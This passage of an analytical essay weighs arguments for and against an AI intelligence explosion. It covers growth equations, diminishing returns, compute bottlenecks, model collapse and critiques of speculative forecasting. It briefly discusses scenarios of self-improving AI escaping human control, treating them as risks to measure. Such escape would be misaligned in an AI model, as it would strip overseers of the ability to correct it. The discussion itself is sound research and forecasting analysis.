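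Bostrom estimates recalcitrance separately for each route to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health run into steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are also hard to improve, since a vast effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. AI may be much easier to improve. If a project lacks only one key insight, finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it. A machine that could read might quickly absorb everything on the internet. A project with money could also buy far more hardware to run the same software. Bostrom admits that the recalcitrance of AI algorithms is hard to judge, but he thinks it could be very low.

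The weakness in the last two reasons is that they assume a machine would reach human level before its developers had made the easy improvements. As a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argues, a company that can improve a mediocre system with more text or hardware has every reason to do so straight away. Language models have borne this out, since they learned from much of the public internet while still well below human level at many tasks. A fair objection in another comment there is that large leaps from a missing insight seem rare, and that one could say any unfinished technology is missing an insight.

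The guide also examines whether more money leads to faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis, but the charts of technical progress show surprisingly little response. The first stage of Bostrom's account requires extra effort to produce extra progress, which apparently did not happen here, though a single technology is weak evidence.

Bostrom works through a numerical example in which, Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that if optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. Intelligence can reach infinity in 18 months only if optimisation power rises more than proportionately or recalcitrance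 falls as the machine improves.

Recalcitrance could just as well rise. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by a constant amount each year, with no explosion. Benthall's complaint that Bostrom never mentions this possibility is unfair, because Bostrom expects diminishing returns on several routes and eventually for emulated brains too. But his argument depends on recalcitrance staying low from crossover to superintelligence, and his reasons for expecting this mostly concern the period around human level.

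Benthall then tries to show that recalcitrance must become high for one essential skill, prediction. He models a system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The system can calculate more accurately, until its accuracy is perfect, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot sensibly improve its starting assumptions without data, and it cannot get new data by rewriting its own code. Better prediction therefore requires more hardware and more information from outside. This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent by thinking in isolation, but it is much weaker if a company can buy more hardware and collect more data for the machine. It also leaves open how far above human ability the limits are. Benthall does not regard the argument as decisive.

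### The growth equation

More precise models replace the two vague quantities with one equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August 2026, begins with the form that most recent work uses:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here *A* is some measure of the AI's capability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant *k* scales that rate. The exponent *r* determines how the rate depends on capability, so doubling *A* multiplies the rate by 2^r.

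Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). If *r* is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises, and growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the rate keeps rising and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Kremer's simple rule for population (r = 2) and Roodman's fit to world output (r = 1.55).

The value of *r* for AI research comes from a standard model of how research produces ideas, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

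dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is now the stock of ideas or the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work and difficulty coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers working at once doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.74 if λ = 0.8. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

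With a fixed human workforce, growth in this model is always slower than exponential, because *A* has an exponent below 1. The change comes when AI systems do the research. Following earlier work by Davidson and colleagues, Ord takes *A* to be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it yields from a given amount of computing. If *C* is the amount of computing, then

L = C × A

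and substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays constant, the part in brackets is simply *k*, and the exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β.

The 1 is there because researchers build on what already exists. Adding λ accounts for the extra AI labour that greater efficiency provides, and subtracting β accounts for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So *r* exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning the extra labour from each improvement more than offsets the added difficulty.

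Two illustrative cases show how much depends on this difference. In both, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.3, and adding up the time that each small increase takes gives a blow-up after

1 / (k × (r − 1)) = 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 years.

If λ is still 0.8 but β = 1, then r = 0.8 and the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)⁵, where t is the time in years. After ten years, A is 3⁵ = 243 times its starting value. The exponential case lies between these two cases.

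| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | infinite after 3.3 years |

Growth slower than exponential can still be fast, as the first column shows. Exponential growth can also be slow, and Thorstad points out that at 2% a year a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. The pace depends on *k* as well as on *r*. The exponent determines whether there is a blow-up at all, but *k* affects how soon it comes. With a *k* of 0.1 a year, everything in the table would take ten times as long, and the blow-up would come after 33 years.

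After one year, the three columns are also hard to tell apart because measurements of AI capability are so rough. Ord goes further and concludes that, without assuming a particular form for the equation, no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out a coming blow-up, because that depends on how research behaves at levels of *A* that nobody has reached. An *r* above 1 in current data would be only limited evidence for an explosion.

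The derivation also exposes a problem with recalcitrance. Benthall noted that Bostrom gives no units for any of his quantities. Suppose β = 0.5, the number of researchers stays fixed and *A* rises from 1 to 4. The researchers now add twice as much to *A* each year because they have more to build on, but the percentage increase is half what it was. Recalcitrance has therefore fallen if progress is measured in absolute terms, but risen if it is measured in percentage terms. Without units, the claim that recalcitrance will "stay low" has no definite meaning.

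A limitation more important than the choice of numbers is that *A* measures efficiency, so the model describes a growing workforce of AI researchers of fixed ability, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He suggests that it gives something like a lower bound, since developers could also work on making the systems more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture. But a vast number of such workers is not superintelligence in Bostrom's or Chalmers's sense, and Ord says nobody has filled this gap with a model of intelligence itself.

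### Improvement in rounds

The equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research at once. But developers have to design and manufacture a chip, or train and deploy a model, before it can contribute to the next one. Ord's main correction is to account for these delays, which changes the conclusions about singularities more than any adjustment to λ or β.

If each round takes exactly a year, then in the r = 1.3 case *A* goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, because a full year's improvement at the starting rate adds 1. After three years *A* is about 11, compared with 2,154 in the continuous version. After four years it is about 35, while the continuous version has already become infinite. After ten years it is about 250 million, which is extremely fast growth but still finite.

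If every round takes at least some minimum time, *A* cannot become infinite by any given date, whatever the exponent. Only finitely many rounds fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, to a finite value. *A* can therefore become infinite in finite time only if the rounds become arbitrarily short.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers's example of ever faster machines takes its series from Solomonoff.

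Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit before a fixed date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their lengths would approach zero, but their total would still grow without limit, passing ten years after about 12,000 rounds. If they took 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 of a year and so on, the total would be about 1.6 years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the ancient philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps.

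The size of the gains matters little. Their sum only has to grow without limit, which it does even if *A* rises by 1 each round. Ord proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a singularity. There is therefore no singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly, even when each gain is far larger than everything before it. Small and diminishing gains are enough when the rounds shorten fast enough, as long as the sum of the gains has no limit. The time each round takes, called the generation time, is therefore the deciding quantity, and most earlier models leave it out.

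It is very hard to see how generation time could approach zero. Some loops are short, such as a program that rewrites the instructions around an unchanged model, but they improve only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades. Ord thinks AI could cut each of these times substantially, but that each would still have some minimum.

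If no round in Solomonoff's series could take less than a month, perhaps because of manufacturing, the first five doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, and each later one would take a month. At the four-year mark, when the original series reaches its singularity, computing would be 64 times as fast as at the start. It would then keep doubling every month, a factor of 4,096 in each further year. The one-month minimum removes the singularity, but growth would still be so fast that hardly anyone living through it would be reassured.

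Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. The yearly rounds with r = 1.3 grow this way, since the percentage gain rises each time. In continuous models this is a narrow special case, which occurs, for example, if *A* grows in proportion to *A* × log *A*. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he could not see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. When improvement comes in rounds, accelerating growth usually follows this pattern. If some measure of AI rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be alarming, but Ord is right that it would not be a sign of an approaching singularity.

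### Where every model stops

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Those who use these equations mean that a curve may fit for a time before it stops fitting. That is a reasonable way to use a model. If AI capability rose a millionfold and then levelled off, a hyperbolic curve might describe almost all of the rise but not how it ends.

In the basic equation, growth with *r* below 1 slows but never stops, so even the 243-fold case continues upwards for ever. Adding a term that is negligible at first and large later makes the curve level off at a ceiling. That ceiling might lie at the limits of any possible reasoner, since even a perfect one has to do experiments to learn about the world. It might also lie much lower, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or at the point where there is no suitable training data. Ord warns against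 assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached something like omniscience.

He thinks it quite plausible that progress would go through four phases. It is exponential while humans do the research, then faster than exponential while AI takes over and the rounds of improvement get shorter. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress is exponential again but much steeper, and it finally flattens as it nears a ceiling. This sequence depends on the assumption that each round improves capability by a fixed percentage. If the gains per round shrank, the steep phase could be brief or might never come.

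Whether progress counts as a blow-up depends partly on the measure. Chess programs improve roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by winning odds. Ord shows that this kind of rescaling cannot create or remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without bound whenever the quantity does. Other kinds of rescaling can create one. If a system's error rate fell to zero by some date, the average time between its failures would become infinite on that date, even though the system had only stopped making mistakes. He makes a similar point about the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and a system could achieve that while still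 lacking creativity or the ability to go on learning.

The practical concern remains even after all these corrections. Ord considers an AI that makes research ten times as fast, after which growth never accelerates again. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier pace. Safety researchers, and institutions that still worked at human speed, would have one year to respond to that progress.

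## The case that the premises are too weak

Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on machine intelligence continuing to grow quickly for a long time, which Thorstad disputes. Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, or that the world would change as fast as the laboratories. Several of these doubts are well founded, but they count against different claims, and some barely lower the chance of an intelligence explosion.

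### What Thorstad is attacking

The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will cause a break in human history. Exponential growth accelerates in the amount added each year, but its percentage rate stays constant, and most defenders mean something faster than that.

The break in history is the most demanding part of the hypothesis. Thorstad cites defenders who have in mind a machine at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human, along with Chalmers's comparison between humans and mice. Fast growth that ended well short of this would not confirm the hypothesis. Thorstad could still be right even if AI made research ten times as fast and progress then stopped accelerating, which is the case that worries Ord.

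Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises this to about 1%, and evidence a hundred times as likely raises it to about 9%, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough. But the result depends heavily on the starting probability, which Thorstad never gives. One in a thousand would be hard to defend as the starting probability for the weaker claim that AI will speed up AI research severalfold for a few years.

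Thorstad does not say that an explosion is physically impossible, and he has softened his wording. In his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In the published version, he calls them "undersupported" and recommends "low credence". He gives no number in either, so a reader he convinces still can't tell whether to assign a probability of 5% or one in a million.

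### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's main evidence is that research gets harder as it goes on. Many social scientists think this happens because the easiest ideas are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

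Computer chips are a closer comparison. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, measures research productivity by dividing this growth rate by the research effort behind it. By that measure, productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

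Thorstad expects self-improving AI to meet the same decline. AI systems doing research might handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, but they would face the same dwindling supply of ideas. He says even a small decline compounds into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

Gains compound too, however, and the chip figures allow a comparison. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, a rise of about three millionfold. Meanwhile the research needed for one more doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more than the one before:

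18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14.

If each doubling of chip density also doubled the available research effort, that effort would grow by 100% a round while the effort needed for each doubling grew by 14%, so the rounds would get shorter. In the growth equation, β would be only about a fifth of λ, well inside the range where growth explodes. The chip industry never had much of this feedback, because a better chip does not create more engineers. The best-known figures on diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion. They are evidence against one only if improved machines add much less to research than this assumes, or if AI is much harder to improve than chips were.

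### How much a better machine adds

Thorstad thinks improved machines add much less. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but that few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

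If he is right, the calculation gives a different result. Suppose research effort grows by only one unit with each doubling of density, reaching ten times the original after ten doublings and thirty times after thirty, while the research needed per doubling still rises by 14% each time. Progress speeds up at first because the rounds get shorter. But by the thirtieth doubling, the research needed has grown more than fiftyfold and the effort only thirtyfold, and each later round takes longer than the one before.

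But the scores may understate the gains, since the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is a candidate, but a system that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at designing AI.

A more serious problem is that spare computing power can run more copies of a system as well as a more intelligent one. Doubling the capacity doubles the number of copies, though they may duplicate one another's work. Ord's labour explosion doesn't require the copies to be more intelligent than the original. Thorstad's argument therefore makes an explosion in the intelligence of individual systems less likely, but casts much less doubt on an explosion in the amount of research.

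### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even a vast number of AI researchers might be held back by a shortage of something else. Thorstad extends the point about tasks that resist automation to algorithms, and says in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. But progress would not halt if only a tenth of the work resisted automation, since the whole could still become ten times as fast.

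Computing power for experiments is likely to be the scarce input in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers can replace it, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully, and an explosion requires only that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon end up waiting for machines. Better software alone could then cause an explosion only if each improvement made the next one easier, in which case even a fixed human staff would set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

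One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. It estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, well above 1. The study then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive even relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

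Both estimates rest on 27 observations and the assumption that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Someone who finds the two models equally credible should roughly halve the probability they would assign to a software-only explosion if computing were no obstacle. The result has little bearing on a slower loop in which AI also helps make more chips.

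*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes possible shortages of human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do from possible shortages of computing power for experiments, training models and running them. Any of these shortages could limit how much improvements in AI speed up further progress, and a company that solved one might run into another.

Research cannot remove physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that denser circuits are harder to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions. Such limits guarantee that growth will stop somewhere, but they give no reason to expect it to stop near human level. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, so hardware far more efficient than today's is evidently physically possible. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical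 Framework for AI Singularity*, look for measurable conditions that would rule out runaway growth in finite time. Even under those conditions, AI could still improve a thousandfold in a decade.

### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom meet the burden

Thorstad also thinks the opposing arguments are weak. Chalmers uses the example of Turing to support his proportionality thesis, but Thorstad dismisses it as a single observation from the very start of computing and no guide to later rounds of self-improvement.

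Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone doesn't fix the example, because it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. In both cases Thorstad is right about the example, but he has shown only that the thesis lacks evidence, not that it is false.

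Thorstad also considers each of Bostrom's other reasons. He accepts that refined brain emulations, more reading material and more hardware would help, but finds no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. He says the appeal to a single missing insight merely restates the hope of an intelligence explosion, as does Bostrom's suggestion that a system might suddenly start to progress through general reasoning.

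Thorstad's last criticism of Bostrom is only half right. Bostrom's numerical example assumes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thinks fits Moore's law and advances in software. On that assumption, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capacity. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and concludes that recalcitrance increased.

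Recalcitrance did increase if it is measured by how much research a doubling takes. But Bostrom's equation uses the absolute amount that each unit of effort adds. Eighteen times the effort added about three million times as many transistors a year, so on his measure recalcitrance fell more than 150,000-fold. He assumed a larger fall, but his equation still gives an explosion if effort then grows in proportion to capacity. Thorstad's objection succeeds only when he combines it with his other point, that hardware capacity is not intelligence.

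He is still right that neither philosopher has shown that rapid growth would last. The later growth models do not show it either, but they reduce much of the dispute to quantities that economists can try to measure.

### Many abilities instead of one

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but other critics do not. People and machines have many abilities, which need not improve together. If one system is better at proving theorems and another at negotiating, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. Unless those weights are specified, "a thousand times as intelligent as a human" has no definite meaning. Thorstad asks anyone who makes claims that large to say what they are measuring. One candidate he mentions is AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires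 new skills.

This objection doesn't defeat Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field is superior on almost any weighting of the fields. It doesn't defeat Chalmers's restated argument either, since that argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. The weak point is the step from an explosion in programming to superiority at everything else. If abilities are largely separate, many of them need their own training data and tests, and some may hardly improve.

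If this criticism is right, we should expect an uneven intelligence explosion. Extremely rapid progress in software would remain about as likely, but a machine soon surpassing people at everything would become less likely, perhaps much less, because that would depend on many separate successes.

### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson accepts that growth could be extremely fast, since his own growth modes predict an economy that doubles in weeks, but he denies that it would start and stay in one place. He argued this at length with Yudkowsky in 2008, and again in 2014 after Bostrom's book appeared. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people, who trade with and copy one another. A project that relied on its own improvements would have to be better at improving itself than everyone else put together.

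How hard it would be for one project to overtake the rest of the world depends on how fast the project grows. A project that starts as a thousandth of the world economy, and doubles every year while the rest doesn't grow, needs ten years to catch up. Rivals would have those ten years to copy its methods and hire its staff. If it doubled every month, they would have ten months. A leading project could also use everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would not need to match the whole world's research by itself.

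The AI industry is more concentrated than Hanson's picture of innovation suggests, though no single company has pulled far ahead. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to fast take-off, describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly. If Hanson is right, one project is unlikely to outgrow everyone else, but a worldwide explosion with more participants remains just as likely.

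### Learning without outside feedback

Some researchers have looked for formal limits on self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, collects the main results. Several of these results concern models that train on their own output.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if a model's successor learns only to match those probabilities, it can at best be an exact copy. In practice the successor learns from a finite sample, so rare possibilities drop out by chance. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, training on a sample of *N* examples removes on average 1/*N* of the remaining diversity each round. With a thousand examples a round,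 half the diversity is gone after about 700 rounds, and nothing in the process restores it. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

Outside information can prevent it, and the dispute is about how much is necessary. Chen and colleagues report Zenil's original claim that a loop must degenerate if the outside share of its information shrinks towards zero. In the later version, Zenil and colleagues withdraw this as too strong. Suppose that outside data makes up 1/2 of the first round, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third, and so on. After 99 rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is

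1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100.

The error keeps falling towards zero even after the outside share of the data has shrunk to 1%. If that share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error never goes away. Outside data can therefore keep reducing the error towards zero even as its share shrinks to nothing, provided that the share shrinks slowly enough.

Outside feedback doesn't have to come from people either. A Go program can generate all its own games, because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof however confident the model is, and timing a rewritten program shows whether it runs faster. Much of AI research has similar checks. Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal proof down to a model's confidence in its own answer, and observe that self-improvement works best where the checks are strongest. They call this a qualitative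 pattern, and most of the papers behind it are only months old.

One experiment in the survey shows the contrast on a small scale. DeVilling (2025) had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again.

A different kind of limit comes from the theory of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) uses the fact that a system modified a finite number of times stays in the same class of computational power, which roughly means that it could solve the same problems given unlimited time and memory. Chen and colleagues take this result to rule out the leap in capability assumed in scenarios of an intelligence explosion. This reads too much into the result, because a superintelligence would only need to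 solve ordinary, computable problems much faster and better than people do, and the result sets no limit on that.

The survey leaves two large questions open. Nobody has measured how much outside feedback is needed at minimum to sustain improvement. Nobody knows whether AI systems can learn to choose worthwhile research directions either, and there is no reliable way to check whether a direction is worthwhile. In one encouraging case, an automated system spent several weeks improving a language model, detected that its own test scores no longer tracked an outside measure, and changed its search in response, though people had set its objective.

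Chen and colleagues also stress that none of these results limits what AI can achieve while people choose the direction. Explosive improvement in a completely closed loop looks nearly impossible, but this hardly lowers the probability of an explosion, because no developer has to close the loop completely. The need for human judgement is a more serious obstacle, because if it persists, people will have to take part in every round, and their pace will limit how short the rounds can get.

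### From the laboratory to the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that progress in the laboratory would quickly change anything outside it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improving AI methods from building useful applications, and both from adoption. People and organisations can adopt a technology only as fast as they can change their habits, rules and ways of working, and in fields such as medicine the need for safety slows them further. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, however fast the methods improve.

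They have since explained that "normal" does not mean unimportant. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid take-off. Both sides agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They therefore disagree largely about whether this will happen.

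A simulation in Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, suggests how much delays in the world limit what intelligence can gain. It models an agent that repeatedly chooses an idea to test, and defines the agent's intelligence as the chance that it picks the best idea available instead of choosing at random. An agent with an intelligence of 90% can never be more than nine times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10%, however hard the problem is. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital and a hundred times faster. When some steps also required slow official approval, the more intelligent agent's advantage in the digital case fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

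The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions. His agent tests one idea at a time, and greater intelligence never helps it devise a quicker test. Real laboratories can run thousands of tests at once. The simulation is still a good reason to doubt the fastest take-off stories, in which a superintelligence transforms medicine or manufacturing within days.

AI research is different, because most of it is digital and takes place inside the companies that would use the results. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields weaken his argument. A laboratory could automate its own research long before hospitals or factories reorganised, although it might need their business to pay for its chips. Some harmful uses don't depend on adoption either, since an AI system that breaks into computers doesn't need its victims to change how they work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, an explosion would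 probably take decades to transform the wider economy, but it could still happen, and few people outside the laboratories might notice for some time.

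## The objection that speculative scenarios misdirect ethics

Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what AI will do, while other critics object to how people argue about it. Their objection could be right even if an intelligence explosion is possible. They argue that debating technologies that don't exist leads people to treat possibilities as facts and draws attention away from technologies already in use. The most careful version of this view is nearly twenty years old and mainly concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

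### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, criticises people who debated immortality, mind-reading machines and other escapes from human limits as if these were already on the way. His example about ageing shows how the mistake happens:

1. Someone names a technology that might one day exist: if researchers learn to stop ageing, people could live indefinitely.
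2. They add a consequence that would matter a great deal: then withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
3. The consequence is so serious that it seems to demand a response now.
4. The debate turns to the response, and nobody goes back to ask whether researchers can stop ageing.

By the end of the argument, anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. Nordmann's term for this is foreshortening the conditional. A conditional is a statement of the form "if A, then B", and asserting it does not mean asserting A or B. He considers the full sentence about ageing legitimate; the error is to act as though someone had established A. He names nobody who explicitly made the accusation of murder, so the example is partly his own construction. The closest he comes is a remark by the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between saving people with medicine and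 saving them by defeating ageing.

Extrapolation often replaces the missing evidence. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, such devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. But two measurements are not enough to establish the shape of a trend. If the rate rose by the same amount every year, it would reach about 170 bits a minute by 2020, or some 20 letters. If it grew twentyfold every four years, it would exceed a million bits a minute.

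Nordmann's deeper objection is that no existing trend leads from spelling words by concentrating to reading thoughts, because it isn't clear that a thought is a thing located in one person's brain. In 2006, lawyers and data-protection experts were nonetheless discussing whether brain images needed privacy protection because they might reveal thoughts.

He finds the same mistake in the claim that society must prepare for global abundance in case factories can assemble goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years. Here people confuse physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) with technical possibility (what humans can build). Likewise, Chalmers's argument that the brain is a machine supports the physical possibility of human-level AI, but engineers might still be unable to build it.

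Nordmann does not oppose every warning about the future. "If warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within decades" also draws an alarming consequence from a supposition. In that case, he says, people first asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether they could stop it. Evidence can help to answer these questions, which are largely about the past and present. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since climate forecasts also depend on models and on what people decide to do. But he is right that someone has to examine the "if" before anyone treats the "then" as a duty.

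He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on mind-reading takes time away from deep-brain stimulation, a treatment that already alters patients' movements and moods when it is switched on or off. He adds that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are, and so cannot say whether radically enhanced humans would be better off. This second objection applies only partly to AI. It counts against optimistic forecasts of minds merging with machines, but people can ask whether they could switch off a superintelligence without imagining being one.

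### Superintelligence and the missing "if"

The same mistake can occur in a claim about superintelligence, such as "If AI systems learn to improve themselves, they will soon escape human control, so we must decide now which values to give them." The sentence moves from a supposition to a prediction that the systems will soon escape, and then to a task based on that prediction. It leaves out whether the gains would continue and how short each round of improvement could become, which are the points on which the growth models differ. It also assumes that rapid improvement means loss of control.

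A sound version of the argument starts from what companies are doing now, which is trying to automate AI research. If the rounds of improvement become short and the gains continue, people may have little time to correct mistakes, so someone should measure how long the rounds take and whether the gains continue.

Nordmann criticizes a passage on AI that Bostrom published in 2006. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, and that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thinks Bostrom infers equal probability from uncertainty. He compares this to the creationist argument that biologists who can't offer absolute proof of evolution should accept creationism as just one more unproven theory.

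The comparison is harsh. Bostrom says that both assumptions lack support, which is not the same as calling them equally likely, and he asks only that people consider the possibility. But Nordmann is right that failing to rule something out is a very weak reason to spend time on it, since ethicists can't study everything that nobody can rule out. Bostrom needed to offer some positive evidence about machines, and he gave none in this passage.

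Several of the arguments for concern are explicitly conditional. Chalmers writes "absent defeaters" into every premise and says which premise a doubter should attack. Ord asks what would follow if AI made research ten times as fast, without claiming that it will. A calculation of expected harm can also account for the condition, because it multiplies the harm by the probability that the condition is met. It goes wrong when somebody invents that probability, or when the harm is so large that nobody checks it.

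The objection is stronger against confident forecasts. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges two works from that year, *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He says both depend on an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and then to lethal misalignment (AI whose goals conflict fatally with human survival). If "almost certainly" means 90%, and the scenario needs all three steps, then each step must be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it. The evidence on diminishing returns and bottlenecks doesn't support that much confidence even in the first step, the intelligence explosion.

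The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, but a title can't show whether an argument treats its condition as already met. Someone who says "if anyone builds it, everyone dies, so nobody should build it" is trying to prevent the condition from being met. They need to believe only that someone might succeed in building superintelligence unless others stop them, not that it is coming regardless. The argument still needs evidence that success is near enough to justify the sacrifices stopping would require, and that the deaths would follow.

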